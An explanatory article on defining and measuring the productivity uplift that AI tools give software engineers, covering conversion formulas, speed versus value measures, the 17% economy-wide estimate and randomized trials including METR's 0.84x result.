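# Human Uplift from AI Assistance in Software Work: Definition, Measurement and Use in Forecasting

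## What uplift is and why forecasters use it

Uplift, in research on AI and work, is the ratio of a person's productivity with access to AI to the same person's productivity without it:

uplift = productivity with AI ÷ productivity without AI

An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, 2x means a person gets twice as much done, and anything below 1x means AI slows them down. Most of the research is about software engineers, and much of it is about engineers and researchers at AI companies, whose speed affects how soon the next AI system arrives.

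The ratio compares the same person at the same date with and without AI. Its denominator, the no-AI case, is a counterfactual, because an engineer who does a task with AI cannot also do it for the first time without AI. Researchers estimate the no-AI case by withholding AI from randomly chosen tasks, by asking people to imagine working without it, or by having a language model guess how long the work would have taken unaided. The research organisation Epoch AI used the last method in a study of engineers' output, and described its results as suggestive of uplift but short of causal evidence, because it had no real no-AI comparison.

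Comparing present output with past output gives a different ratio from uplift. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a figure that Thomas Kwa (2026) of the research nonprofit METR examined in detail. The denominator is Anthropic's own output in earlier years, when the staff and projects were different. Converting the 8x to an uplift requires arguing that AI caused the rise and that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old. The word "baseline" is ambiguous in the same way. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), people use it both for a measurement taken before the tool arrived and for a control group working without the tool, and only the control group supports a claim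 about cause. An uplift figure also needs a stated comparator, because a developer's output without AI agents but with AI autocomplete is a different denominator from their output without either.

AI safety researchers also use "uplift" in a second sense, for the help that a model gives someone trying to cause harm. Anthropic, for example, judged Sonnet 5's "uplift of threat actors" to be limited, referring to people who lack the ability to build chemical or biological weapons. The two senses are easy to confuse because both are expressed as multiples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a table of earlier studies with uplift ratios of 2.53x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70x for Claude Sonnet 4. Those ratios measure performance on weapons-related tasks, not how much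 work an engineer finishes in a week. Forecasts of AI progress use the productivity sense.

Some methodologists would replace the word "uplift", which presupposes that AI helps, with "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. The uplift ratio can also show a negative effect, because it falls below 1 when AI hinders the work. One of the best-known findings in the field is an uplift of 0.84x.

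### Converting the published figures

Few studies print a ratio. Trials usually report how much longer or shorter a task took with AI. If the time changes by a fraction x, the same work takes (1 + x) times as long, and so

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + x)

where x is positive for a slowdown and negative for a saving. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, which gives 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. A second trial, begun that August, found tasks 18% shorter for returning developers and 4% shorter for new recruits.

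| Change in task time | x | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% longer | +0.19 | 0.84x |
| No change | 0 | 1x |
| 4% shorter | −0.04 | 1.04x |
| 18% shorter | −0.18 | 1.22x |
| 50% shorter | −0.50 | 2x |
| 80% shorter | −0.80 | 5x |
| About 92% shorter | −0.92 | about 12x |

The sign of a reported effect is easy to misread because it can refer to either time or productivity. METR reported the second trial's result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took an estimated 18% less time. In a later note on definitions, METR wrote an uplift of eight hours over six hours as +33%, meaning that productivity rose by a third. Confidence intervals for time convert to uplift by the same formula, but the ends change places. The interval for the returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more, which is an uplift of 0.92x to 1.61x, so a small slowdown is still possible.

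A percentage gain in productivity of p gives an uplift of 1 + p. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff, they reported a "50% productivity boost", which is an uplift of 1.5x, whereas a 50% saving in time would be 2x. Anthropic also described the boost as a 2–3x increase on earlier figures, which refers to growth in the boost rather than an uplift of 2x to 3x.

Under this formula, uplift also rises faster as the share of time saved grows. Going from no time saved to 10% saved moves uplift from 1x to 1.11x, while going from 80% to 90% moves it from 5x to 10x. At the high end, a small error in estimating the time saved therefore causes a large error in the multiple. Few people can judge their own hours precisely enough to tell 90% saved from 92%, but that difference changes the reported uplift from 10x to 12.5x.

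Averaging the speedups on individual tasks can overstate the overall speedup. Suppose an engineer's day consists of two tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for one and doesn't change the other. The speedups are 2x and 1x, which average 1.5x, but the day's work takes 25% less time, so the actual speedup for the day is 1.33x.

### From one task to a whole company

The last example involves two levels, the task and the day. Published figures refer to at least five: a single task, the coding part of a job, the whole job, a team, and the pace of a company's research. Uplift can be large at one level and small at the next.

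Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding. AI makes 8 hours of the coding 5x faster, so that part now takes 1.6 hours. If the list of work stays the same, the coding takes 13.6 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.47x. The whole job takes 33.6 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.19x. If the engineer has three teammates who work the same hours without a speedup, the team's work takes 153.6 hours instead of 160, an uplift of 1.04x. All of these figures are correct, and any of them could be reported in a headline. Even if AI did the 8 hours of coding instantly, the uplift for the engineer's whole job would be only 40 ÷ 32, or 1.25x.

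In practice, people change what they work on when AI saves them time. They often spend the freed hours on tasks that AI has made faster, which makes the overall gain much harder to calculate. METR (2026), which estimated time savings from records of sessions with coding agents, gave this as one reason to doubt that a tenfold saving on AI-assisted tasks means ten times the value. Another reason, as in the example, is that people use AI where they expect it to help, and the records leave out the rest of the day's work.

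AI assistance raises a company's research pace less than its researchers' productivity, because progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on people. In Kwa's illustration for Anthropic, 8x as much code corresponds to an uplift of about 2.8x across a researcher's whole job and about 1.8x in the pace of research and development. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions behind these figures, but it is hard to dispute that uplift shrinks in this way so long as AI speeds up coding more than everything else.

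In late 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports two of the results. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The 1.9x is not strictly an uplift, because it compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, not with that of a present-day Anthropic without AI. METR did conclude that most of the acceleration came from AI. It also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

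### Why forecasters want the number

The older way to follow AI progress is through benchmarks, in which researchers score a model's answers to a fixed set of problems. Benchmarks are standardized and easy to rerun, but they leave out the worker who uses the AI. In a comparison of kinds of evidence, METR (2026) noted that benchmark results may overstate what AI does in real use, that they favour tasks which are easy to grade, and that scores are hard to convert into the quantities people care about. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar problem for research and development at AI companies. Scores have risen quickly, but it is unclear how far they translate into productivity given the frictions of real workplaces, and most benchmarks test software engineering while neglecting other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

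Uplift measures how much AI helps a person do a job, so it counts the time spent writing instructions for the AI, waiting, and checking and repairing the result. A model could pass every coding test and still give an uplift near 1x if reviewing its code took as long as writing it by hand. Uplift is only a partial improvement on such tests, since METR also finds the results of its own trials somewhat hard to apply to wider questions, because each trial covers particular people doing particular tasks.

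The wider question for forecasters is usually how far AI is speeding up its own development. Better AI makes researchers more productive, which helps them build better AI sooner, and this loop may reinforce itself. According to Chan and colleagues, dangerous capabilities could then arrive before the defences against them, institutions could have less time to adapt, and fewer people could control AI development, with less oversight. They add that shortages of computing power could weaken the loop, and that there is little direct evidence about its strength. Uplift among AI companies' staff is one of the few quantities that bear on it today. METR calls developer productivity "an important input to AI R&D acceleration", and in its survey of technical workers it ultimately wanted to estimate a multiplier on each employee's contribution to AI research.

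The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses uplift more specifically, to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based its prediction on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The method had two weaknesses. Nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upwards, which could change the predicted date a great deal.

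In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Its forecasters think that uplift grows more regularly than time horizon, and that they can say more confidently what uplift an Automated Coder would imply. They concede that time horizon is easier to measure. Using uplift therefore gives them a clearer target but a much less certain starting point. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present coding uplift at 2x, a considered judgement he reached by weighing trials, company surveys and a colleague's private estimate.

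### Estimates from 0.84x to 12x

METR, the AI Futures Project and the AI companies produce most uplift figures. METR runs trials and surveys and analyses work records. The companies poll their staff and count their code. They have the best access to the facts but also a stake in the answer. The AI Futures Project mostly combines what the others find. Outsiders cannot fully check the companies' figures, even when a third party investigates. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the investigators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

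| Period | Source of the figure | Uplift | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | METR, trial | 0.84x | Time on tasks |
| Late 2025 | METR, second trial | 1.04x and 1.22x | Time on tasks |
| March 2026 | METR, survey | 1.4x to 2x | Value of own work |
| March 2026 | METR, same survey | 3x | Speed on own tasks |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic staff survey, cited by the AI Futures Project | 4x | Own productivity |
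| Mid-2026 | Kwa, model based on code output | about 2.5x | Anthropic researchers' whole job |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's judgement | 2x | Coding at AI companies |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff polls, cited by The Indian Express | about 12x | Own productivity |

The highest figure is about fourteen times the lowest. AI improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026, so part of the increase must be real. But when METR asked the same people the same question about two dates, the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, an increase of only about half. March 2025 also fell during METR's first trial, which measured 0.84x, so recollections and measured times differ even for the same period, though some of the difference may be because the people were different. METR regards the polls behind the 12x figure as very weak evidence. Without them, the figures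 still range from 0.84x to 4x, which is far too wide for a forecast that starts from present uplift.

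## Which tasks are counted: speed, value and the changing mix of work

Part of this range exists because researchers measure different things under one name. Respondents to METR's survey put the speed of their work at 3x and its value at 1.4x to 2x. Both answers can be right, because AI changes what people work on as well as how fast they do it. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Cunningham, an economist at METR, writes that language models let him complete 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day. But much of the extra work is fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he wouldn't otherwise have spent time on, so he thinks his real gain is much smaller than a doubling.

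### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes between old tasks, which are the work a person would do in a typical day without AI available, and new tasks, which are the work the person chooses once it is available. New tasks don't have to involve AI. A weekly meeting that nobody cancels belongs to both lists. METR then defines three ratios:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
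- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the value a person produces with AI, divided by the value they produce without it in the same time, when they can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

Uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks are both speed uplifts, because each compares how long a fixed list of tasks takes with and without AI.

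METR illustrates the difference with an engineer who has an 8-hour day and two kinds of work, writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The value of the day's work is

value = √(documents × pull requests)

so eight pull requests with no documents are worth nothing. Under this formula the engineer always does best by giving half the day to each kind of work, however long each item takes. Without AI that means 4 documents and 4 pull requests, and with AI it means 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

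The old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would now take 6 with it, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5x. Value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Half a day of work then produces 0.8 of a pull request without AI and 4 with it, and the three measures differ much more.

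| | Pull requests 2x faster | Pull requests 5x faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old tasks | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| New tasks | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x (+33%) | 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67x (+67%) |
| Value uplift | 5.66 ÷ 4 = 1.41x (+41%) | 4 ÷ 1.79 = 2.24x (+124%) |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5x (+50%) | 24 ÷ 8 = 3x (+200%) |

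The gap between the three measures grows with the speedup. If AI made pull requests 100x faster, uplift on old tasks would be 1.98x, value uplift 10x and uplift on new tasks 50.5x. Uplift on old tasks could never pass 2x in this example, because the documents would still take as long as they did before, which was half the day. So the choice of measure matters little for a modest tool, but for a very powerful one it can matter more than any error in the timing.

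### Why value falls between the two speed measures

In both examples value uplift is larger than uplift on old tasks and smaller than uplift on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that this holds in general under certain assumptions. Write t⁰ and t¹ for the time each task takes without and with AI, x⁰ and x¹ for the amounts of each task in the old and new lists, and u for value. Adding up over all tasks,

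uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ ÷ Σt¹x⁰

value uplift = u(x¹) ÷ u(x⁰)

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ ÷ Σt¹x¹

The main assumptions are that people divide their time to produce the most value, that they know how much AI speeds up each task, and that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value.

Uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on value uplift, because the engineer could use AI without changing the mix of work. If uplift on old tasks is 1.33x, they could do 1.33 times as much of every old task in the same 8 hours and produce 1.33 times the value. They would change the mix only if the new one produced at least as much value, so value uplift is at least 1.33x.

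Uplift on the new tasks sets the upper limit on how much value has risen. If that uplift is 1.5x, the engineer could have done two thirds of each new task in an 8-hour day without AI, for two thirds of the new value. They chose the old tasks instead, so the old tasks were worth at least that much, and value has risen by a factor of 1.5 at most.

Economists know this result from measuring inflation. Pricing last year's shopping basket at both years' prices overstates the rise in the cost of living, because shoppers move away from whatever has become expensive. Pricing this year's basket the same way understates it. *On the problem of the purchasing power of money* (Diewert and Zelenyuk, 2023) credits the Soviet economist A. A. Konüs with the concept that lies between the two. In 1924 Konüs defined a true cost-of-living index, which compares the cost of reaching the same standard of living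 at two sets of prices. In the uplift version, hours replace money, and the time a task needs replaces its price. AI reduces that time much more for some tasks than for others, so the old mix of tasks understates the benefit and the new mix overstates it.

Cunningham illustrates how much the baskets can differ with an imagined technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so the invention barely lowers the cost of their old basket. If they then start spending 1% of their income on things made of gold, their new basket would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, so by that measure the invention has doubled what they can afford. Neither measure gives a good estimate of how much better off they are.

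When the two limits are close together, a researcher can get a good estimate by averaging them. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, recommends the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In METR's examples this happens to give the exact answer, since √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24. Studies of uplift rarely have all the data the method requires: a list of what people did before AI, a list of what they do now, and the time every item takes with and without AI.

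The assumption that doing twice as much produces twice the value is the easiest to attack, because a second report on a subject is usually worth less than the first. If value in METR's first example were the fourth root of documents × pull requests, it would rise by only 19%, which is less than the uplift on old tasks. Measuring value in hours avoids this problem, because the engineer would still need 1.41 times as long without AI to match the day's value, whichever root is in the formula. Diewert describes a harder problem. People who can afford more tend to buy a different mix of things, even when relative prices stay the same. Each limit then applies to a different standard of living, so the limits no longer bracket a single number. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's economists for their assumptions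 about value. The economists accepted that they had simplified, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

### Hours from before AI or after it

Suppose a person says that AI makes their coding 4x faster, and that they spend 4 hours a day coding and 4 hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Their uplift depends on whether those hours come from a day with AI or a day without it.

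If they describe a workday from before AI, the coding would now take 1 hour and the whole list 5, so uplift is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6x. If they describe one from after AI arrived, the coding would have taken 16 hours without it and the whole list 20, so uplift is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5x. The person may well have spent half of each day coding both before and after, in which case 1.6x is their uplift on old tasks and 2.5x is their uplift on new tasks. If METR's square-root formula described the value of their work, with coding and meetings in place of pull requests and documents, value uplift would be 2x.

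The same ambiguity affects small shares of time. Cunningham's tables imply that a 5x speedup on a tenth of someone's hours gives an overall uplift of 1.09x if that tenth is measured in the workday before AI and the mix of work stays the same, but 1.4x if it is measured in the workday with AI.

People answering a survey think about their current work, so they may count new tasks. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff have done this in the company's surveys and have overestimated their productivity as a result. The problem affects trials too, but less. In METR's first trial, developers did not seem to change which tasks they did in response to AI, so time saved and value gained plausibly moved together. By the second trial, agents had become more capable, and METR reports that some developers were attempting different types of tasks that AI was good at. The time saved on those tasks may not be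 a good guide to the value gained.

### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when nobody would have done them before AI made them quick. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that a person does only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from Cunningham's comparison of AI to a change that makes a Cadillac, a luxury car, cost the same as a Toyota. Buyers who switch get a better car, but their gain is less than the old difference in price, because they were never willing to pay that difference.

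Suppose an engineer spends 7 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, and 1 hour getting an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 107 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 107 ÷ 8, or 13.4x. Uplift on old tasks is 1x, since nothing the engineer used to do has become faster. If the dashboard is worth as much as an hour and a half of ordinary work, value uplift is 8.5 ÷ 8, or 1.06x. If the dashboard would have taken 1,000 hours by hand but was worth the same, uplift on new tasks would be 126x and value uplift would still be 1.06x. Uplift on new tasks has no upper limit, because a more elaborate dashboard can always take longer to build by hand without being more useful.

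The engineer did not build the dashboard when it would have taken 100 hours, but does build it when it takes one. It is therefore worth less than 100 hours of their other work, and presumably at least one hour. Uplift on new tasks nevertheless counts it as the full 100 hours.

The same reasoning applies in a milder form whenever people do more of something because it has become quicker. Suppose the time for a pull request falls from 60 minutes to 30, and an engineer goes from 4 a day to 8. The saving on the original 4 is 2 hours. Counting the same saving on all 8 gives 4 hours, which is too much, because the engineer didn't think the extra 4 were worth an hour each. If the number of pull requests rises linearly as the time for each one falls, the gain is worth 3 hours. Economists draw this gain as an area under a demand curve. Cunningham and Whitfill show the two speed measures as rectangles,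 one smaller than this area and one larger. For a Cadillac task, the first rectangle has almost no width, and the second can exceed the true gain by any factor.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common. One of them began building personal apps with the coding agent Claude Code once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. This reduced months of effort to minutes, but he had not bothered to build the apps with earlier, weaker tools, which suggests that he never valued the apps very highly. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity statistics show only modest growth.

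The evidence on how often this happens is thin and mixed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, cites a Danish survey in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks arising from AI, and 17% did where employers encouraged its use. It also cites an experiment in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, cut the time workers spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks. But the survey question would miss people who did more of a familiar kind of task, and an email assistant gives people fewer new things to attempt than a coding agent, which can take on whole projects. Among technical workers, the gap between speed and value in METR's survey fits the theory, though METR had expected a larger one. It had in mind cases such as an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that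 would have taken 30 times as long by hand, which alone makes the week's speed uplift 3.9x.

### The 17% estimate for the US economy

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, faced the same problem on the scale of a whole economy. They took 100,000 conversations with the Claude chatbot and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup.

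To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a database of the tasks in each US occupation. They weighted each task by Claude's estimate of its share of working time and by its occupation's share of all wages, and they assumed no gain on tasks absent from the sample. They estimated that US labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year over ten years if everyone adopted AI and the models stayed the same.

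METR condenses the calculation into one line. Claude regularly helps with tasks that make up about 11% of US work by wages, and it speeds them up 5x, so

gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 17%

The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up productivity gains across an economy. The rule needs no assumption about how people change their work when gains are small, but for a gain as large as 5x it is accurate only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the faster tasks. METR's engineer does this, always spending half the day on pull requests, and the value in that example rose by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41x. In the present case, value rises by a factor of 5^0.11, or 1.19x, and the logarithm of that factor is the gain in METR's formula. With a fixed list of work, the same figures would give an uplift on old tasks of about 1.10x.

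METR thinks the 11% estimate is probably too high, although its use of a list of old tasks might suggest the opposite, because each entry in O*NET covers a group of different tasks. One entry for secretaries covers the preparation of "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". Suppose a secretary used to spend 4 hours a week on memos that depended on knowing the office, and now spends 2 hours on those and 2 hours using Claude to summarise source material, which nobody had previously thought worth the effort. The group still takes 4 hours, and the conversations show a 5x speedup, but none of the old memos takes less time to write. If this happens often enough within the groups, a very large speedup in the conversations could accompany a very small gain in value.

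METR's objection is that a chatbot that can do a whole translation makes it easier to ask for translations that hardly matter. The Windfall Trust finds METR's examples unconvincing, arguing that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish and that O*NET's entries are already detailed enough. That would be a good reply to a claim that Claude speeds up only certain steps of a translation, but it doesn't address which translations people ask for. How much people substitute towards these less important tasks is still unknown, so METR's objection lowers confidence in the 17% without giving a better figure.

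Tamkin and McCrory also acknowledge that people use AI where they expect it to help most, a bias that METR's session records share. Their estimate leaves out much of the time people spend checking and finishing the work after the conversation ends.

In a follow-up, Anthropic lowered the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. The estimate also ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points depending on how easily workers can replace one kind of task with another. The choice of which tasks to include made an even larger difference. The 1.8-point estimate counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations. When Anthropic included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate rose to roughly 5 points. All of these estimates assume that each O*NET entry has a single speedup, so METR's objection applies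 to all of them.

### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people choose their work well, but they choose based on the speedup they expect from AI, which can differ from the speedup they get. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. The trial's measured speedup of 0.84x conflicts with the theory. The developers were free to work without AI, so if their beliefs had been accurate and they had cared only about getting the work done, they should never have fallen below 1x.

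Such mistakes can reverse the ordering. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example believes that AI speeds up pull requests, but each one takes 75 minutes with AI instead of 60. They move 2 hours from documents to pull requests and finish the day with 2 documents and 4.8 pull requests. The old tasks would take 9 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 0.89x. The new tasks would have taken 6.8 hours without it, so uplift on new tasks is 0.85x. Value falls from 4 to 3.1, a ratio of 0.77x, which is lower than both uplift figures.

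People also use AI to learn how to use it. An engineer may spend a slow week on an agent that isn't yet much help, because they expect to need the skill when the next model arrives. That week's new tasks would show low uplift even if the choice was sensible, since much of the value comes later. METR lists this among the reasons uplift on new tasks could in practice be lower than uplift on old tasks.

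Researchers also have no standard way to divide a working day into tasks. If a researcher records "writing software" as one task, the old and new task lists look the same even when the work has shifted from difficult repairs to easy dashboards. If the researcher records repairs and dashboards separately, the lists differ and so do the three measures. The same problem arises with the secretary's memos, and a database with finer task categories would still have it on a smaller scale.

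Finally, people don't always choose the work that is most valuable to their employer. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which draws on a survey of workers, describes some who spend the time they save on leisure at work or on tasks they find more fulfilling. Both benefit the worker but don't show up in standard measures of productivity. The ordering can still hold if "value" means whatever the worker is trying to achieve, but it need not hold for value to the company. For example, an engineer who uses the saved hours to rewrite an old tool for pleasure could show a high uplift on new tasks while the company gains nothing.

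## Randomized trials with and without AI

Speed uplift and value uplift both depend on how the work would have gone without AI. The most direct way to find out is to withhold AI from some of the work, chosen at random. Without randomization, a comparison mixes the effect of AI with other differences. Developers who like AI may be faster to begin with, or work on newer projects, and even a single developer tends to use AI on the tasks that suit it. Random assignment is unrelated to these differences, so with enough assignments, the work with AI and the work without it become alike in every other respect, including ones that nobody recorded. The difference between their average outcomes is then the effect of AI plus random error, and a confidence interval shows how large that error could plausibly be.

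Researchers can randomize AI use by task or by developer. If they randomize by task, every developer does some work with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out and a small group can be enough. But the developers have to list their tasks in advance and keep switching their AI tools on and off, so they can't reorganize a whole week around AI. What they learn from AI on one task may also help them on a later task without it. Randomizing by developer avoids these problems but requires hundreds or thousands of developers, because some produce many times as much as others.

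### Trials from 2022 to 2024

The early trials tested tools that mostly suggested code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, studied GitHub's Copilot. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, gave Copilot to a random 45 of them, and timed each person until the program passed twelve automatic tests. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, which is 55.8% less time, or an uplift of 2.26x. The confidence interval ran from a 21% to an 89% reduction in time, or an uplift of 1.27x to about 9x.

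*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. The companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams, who continued their normal work, and the researchers counted the pull requests each person completed per week. Across 4,867 developers, those who took up Copilot completed 26% more, an uplift of 1.26x.

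Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. To estimate the effect on actual users, the researchers in essence divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in take-up. For example, if access raised a group's average output by 10% and 40% of the group used the tool, the gain for users would be 25%. The method leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard error on the combined estimate was 10.3 percentage points. The three companies' separate results ranged from 18% to 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and variation this large made the estimate imprecise even with thousands of participants.

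In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers to build a message-logging service in the company's own codebase. A randomly chosen half could use three AI features, including autocomplete and a tool that edits code from written instructions. That half averaged 96 minutes, and the other half averaged 114. After adjusting for seniority and work habits, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, an uplift of 1.27x, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more.

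### METR's early-2025 trial

By 2025 developers also had agents that could search a project, edit several files and run commands. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR studied how such tools affected experienced developers doing real work. The paper criticizes earlier research on two grounds. Some trials used artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server, which probably resembles much of the code that models train on and so favours the AI. Others counted output, which a developer can increase by splitting the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's conventions keep pull request size fairly stable, but METR avoided the question by fixing the tasks before randomizing them and measuring time.

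METR recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, split into tasks of up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI. On AI-allowed tasks they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On no-AI tasks they could still use search engines, but not generative AI, including Copilot-style autocomplete. METR paid them $150 an hour.

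The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task before submitting the code and how long they then spent on changes reviewers asked for. METR used the sum of the two times. About a tenth of the tasks hadn't gone through review when the trial ended, so METR used the average post-review time for the same condition as an estimate.

To estimate the effect of AI, METR fitted the equation

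log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The change in time is then e^β − 1. The forecast is there as a measure of difficulty. Because developers made it before the coin flip, the outcome of the flip can't have influenced it. The adjustment made a real difference here. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the no-AI tasks.

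The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84x (interval 0.72x to 0.98x).

### The gap between belief and measurement

None of the groups METR asked had expected a slowdown on average. The developers' forecasts implied that AI would save them time, and after the trial they still thought it had. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts METR asked to predict the result were further off than the developers.

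| Estimate | Change in task time | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for no-AI tasks. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and their view barely changed after many hours of using it.

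In the Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues found that participants instead underestimated the gain in productivity, putting it at 35% on average, well below what the timings showed. The people who had just used Copilot gave the same average answer as the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration. So in both trials, people learned little from working with AI about how much it helped them. Because the errors went in opposite directions, researchers can't correct people's own estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

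One possible reason for METR's result is that developers mistake ease for speed. Some found that work took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, said in Davison's IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap.

The wider literature shows a similar pattern. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found that results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced substantially more neutral and negative results. Part of that difference may come from what researchers measured. They found 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts across the studies, and a typical study used about five.

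### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors, since developers who believed AI was helping had no reason to stop using it. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts and smaller on unfamiliar ones. One developer, new to a tool called Git hooks, thought AI had saved them three hours.

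The other three causes were limitations of the AI. It did worse in large, complicated codebases. It was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to its code, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away. It also lacked knowledge the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay because older software depended on them.

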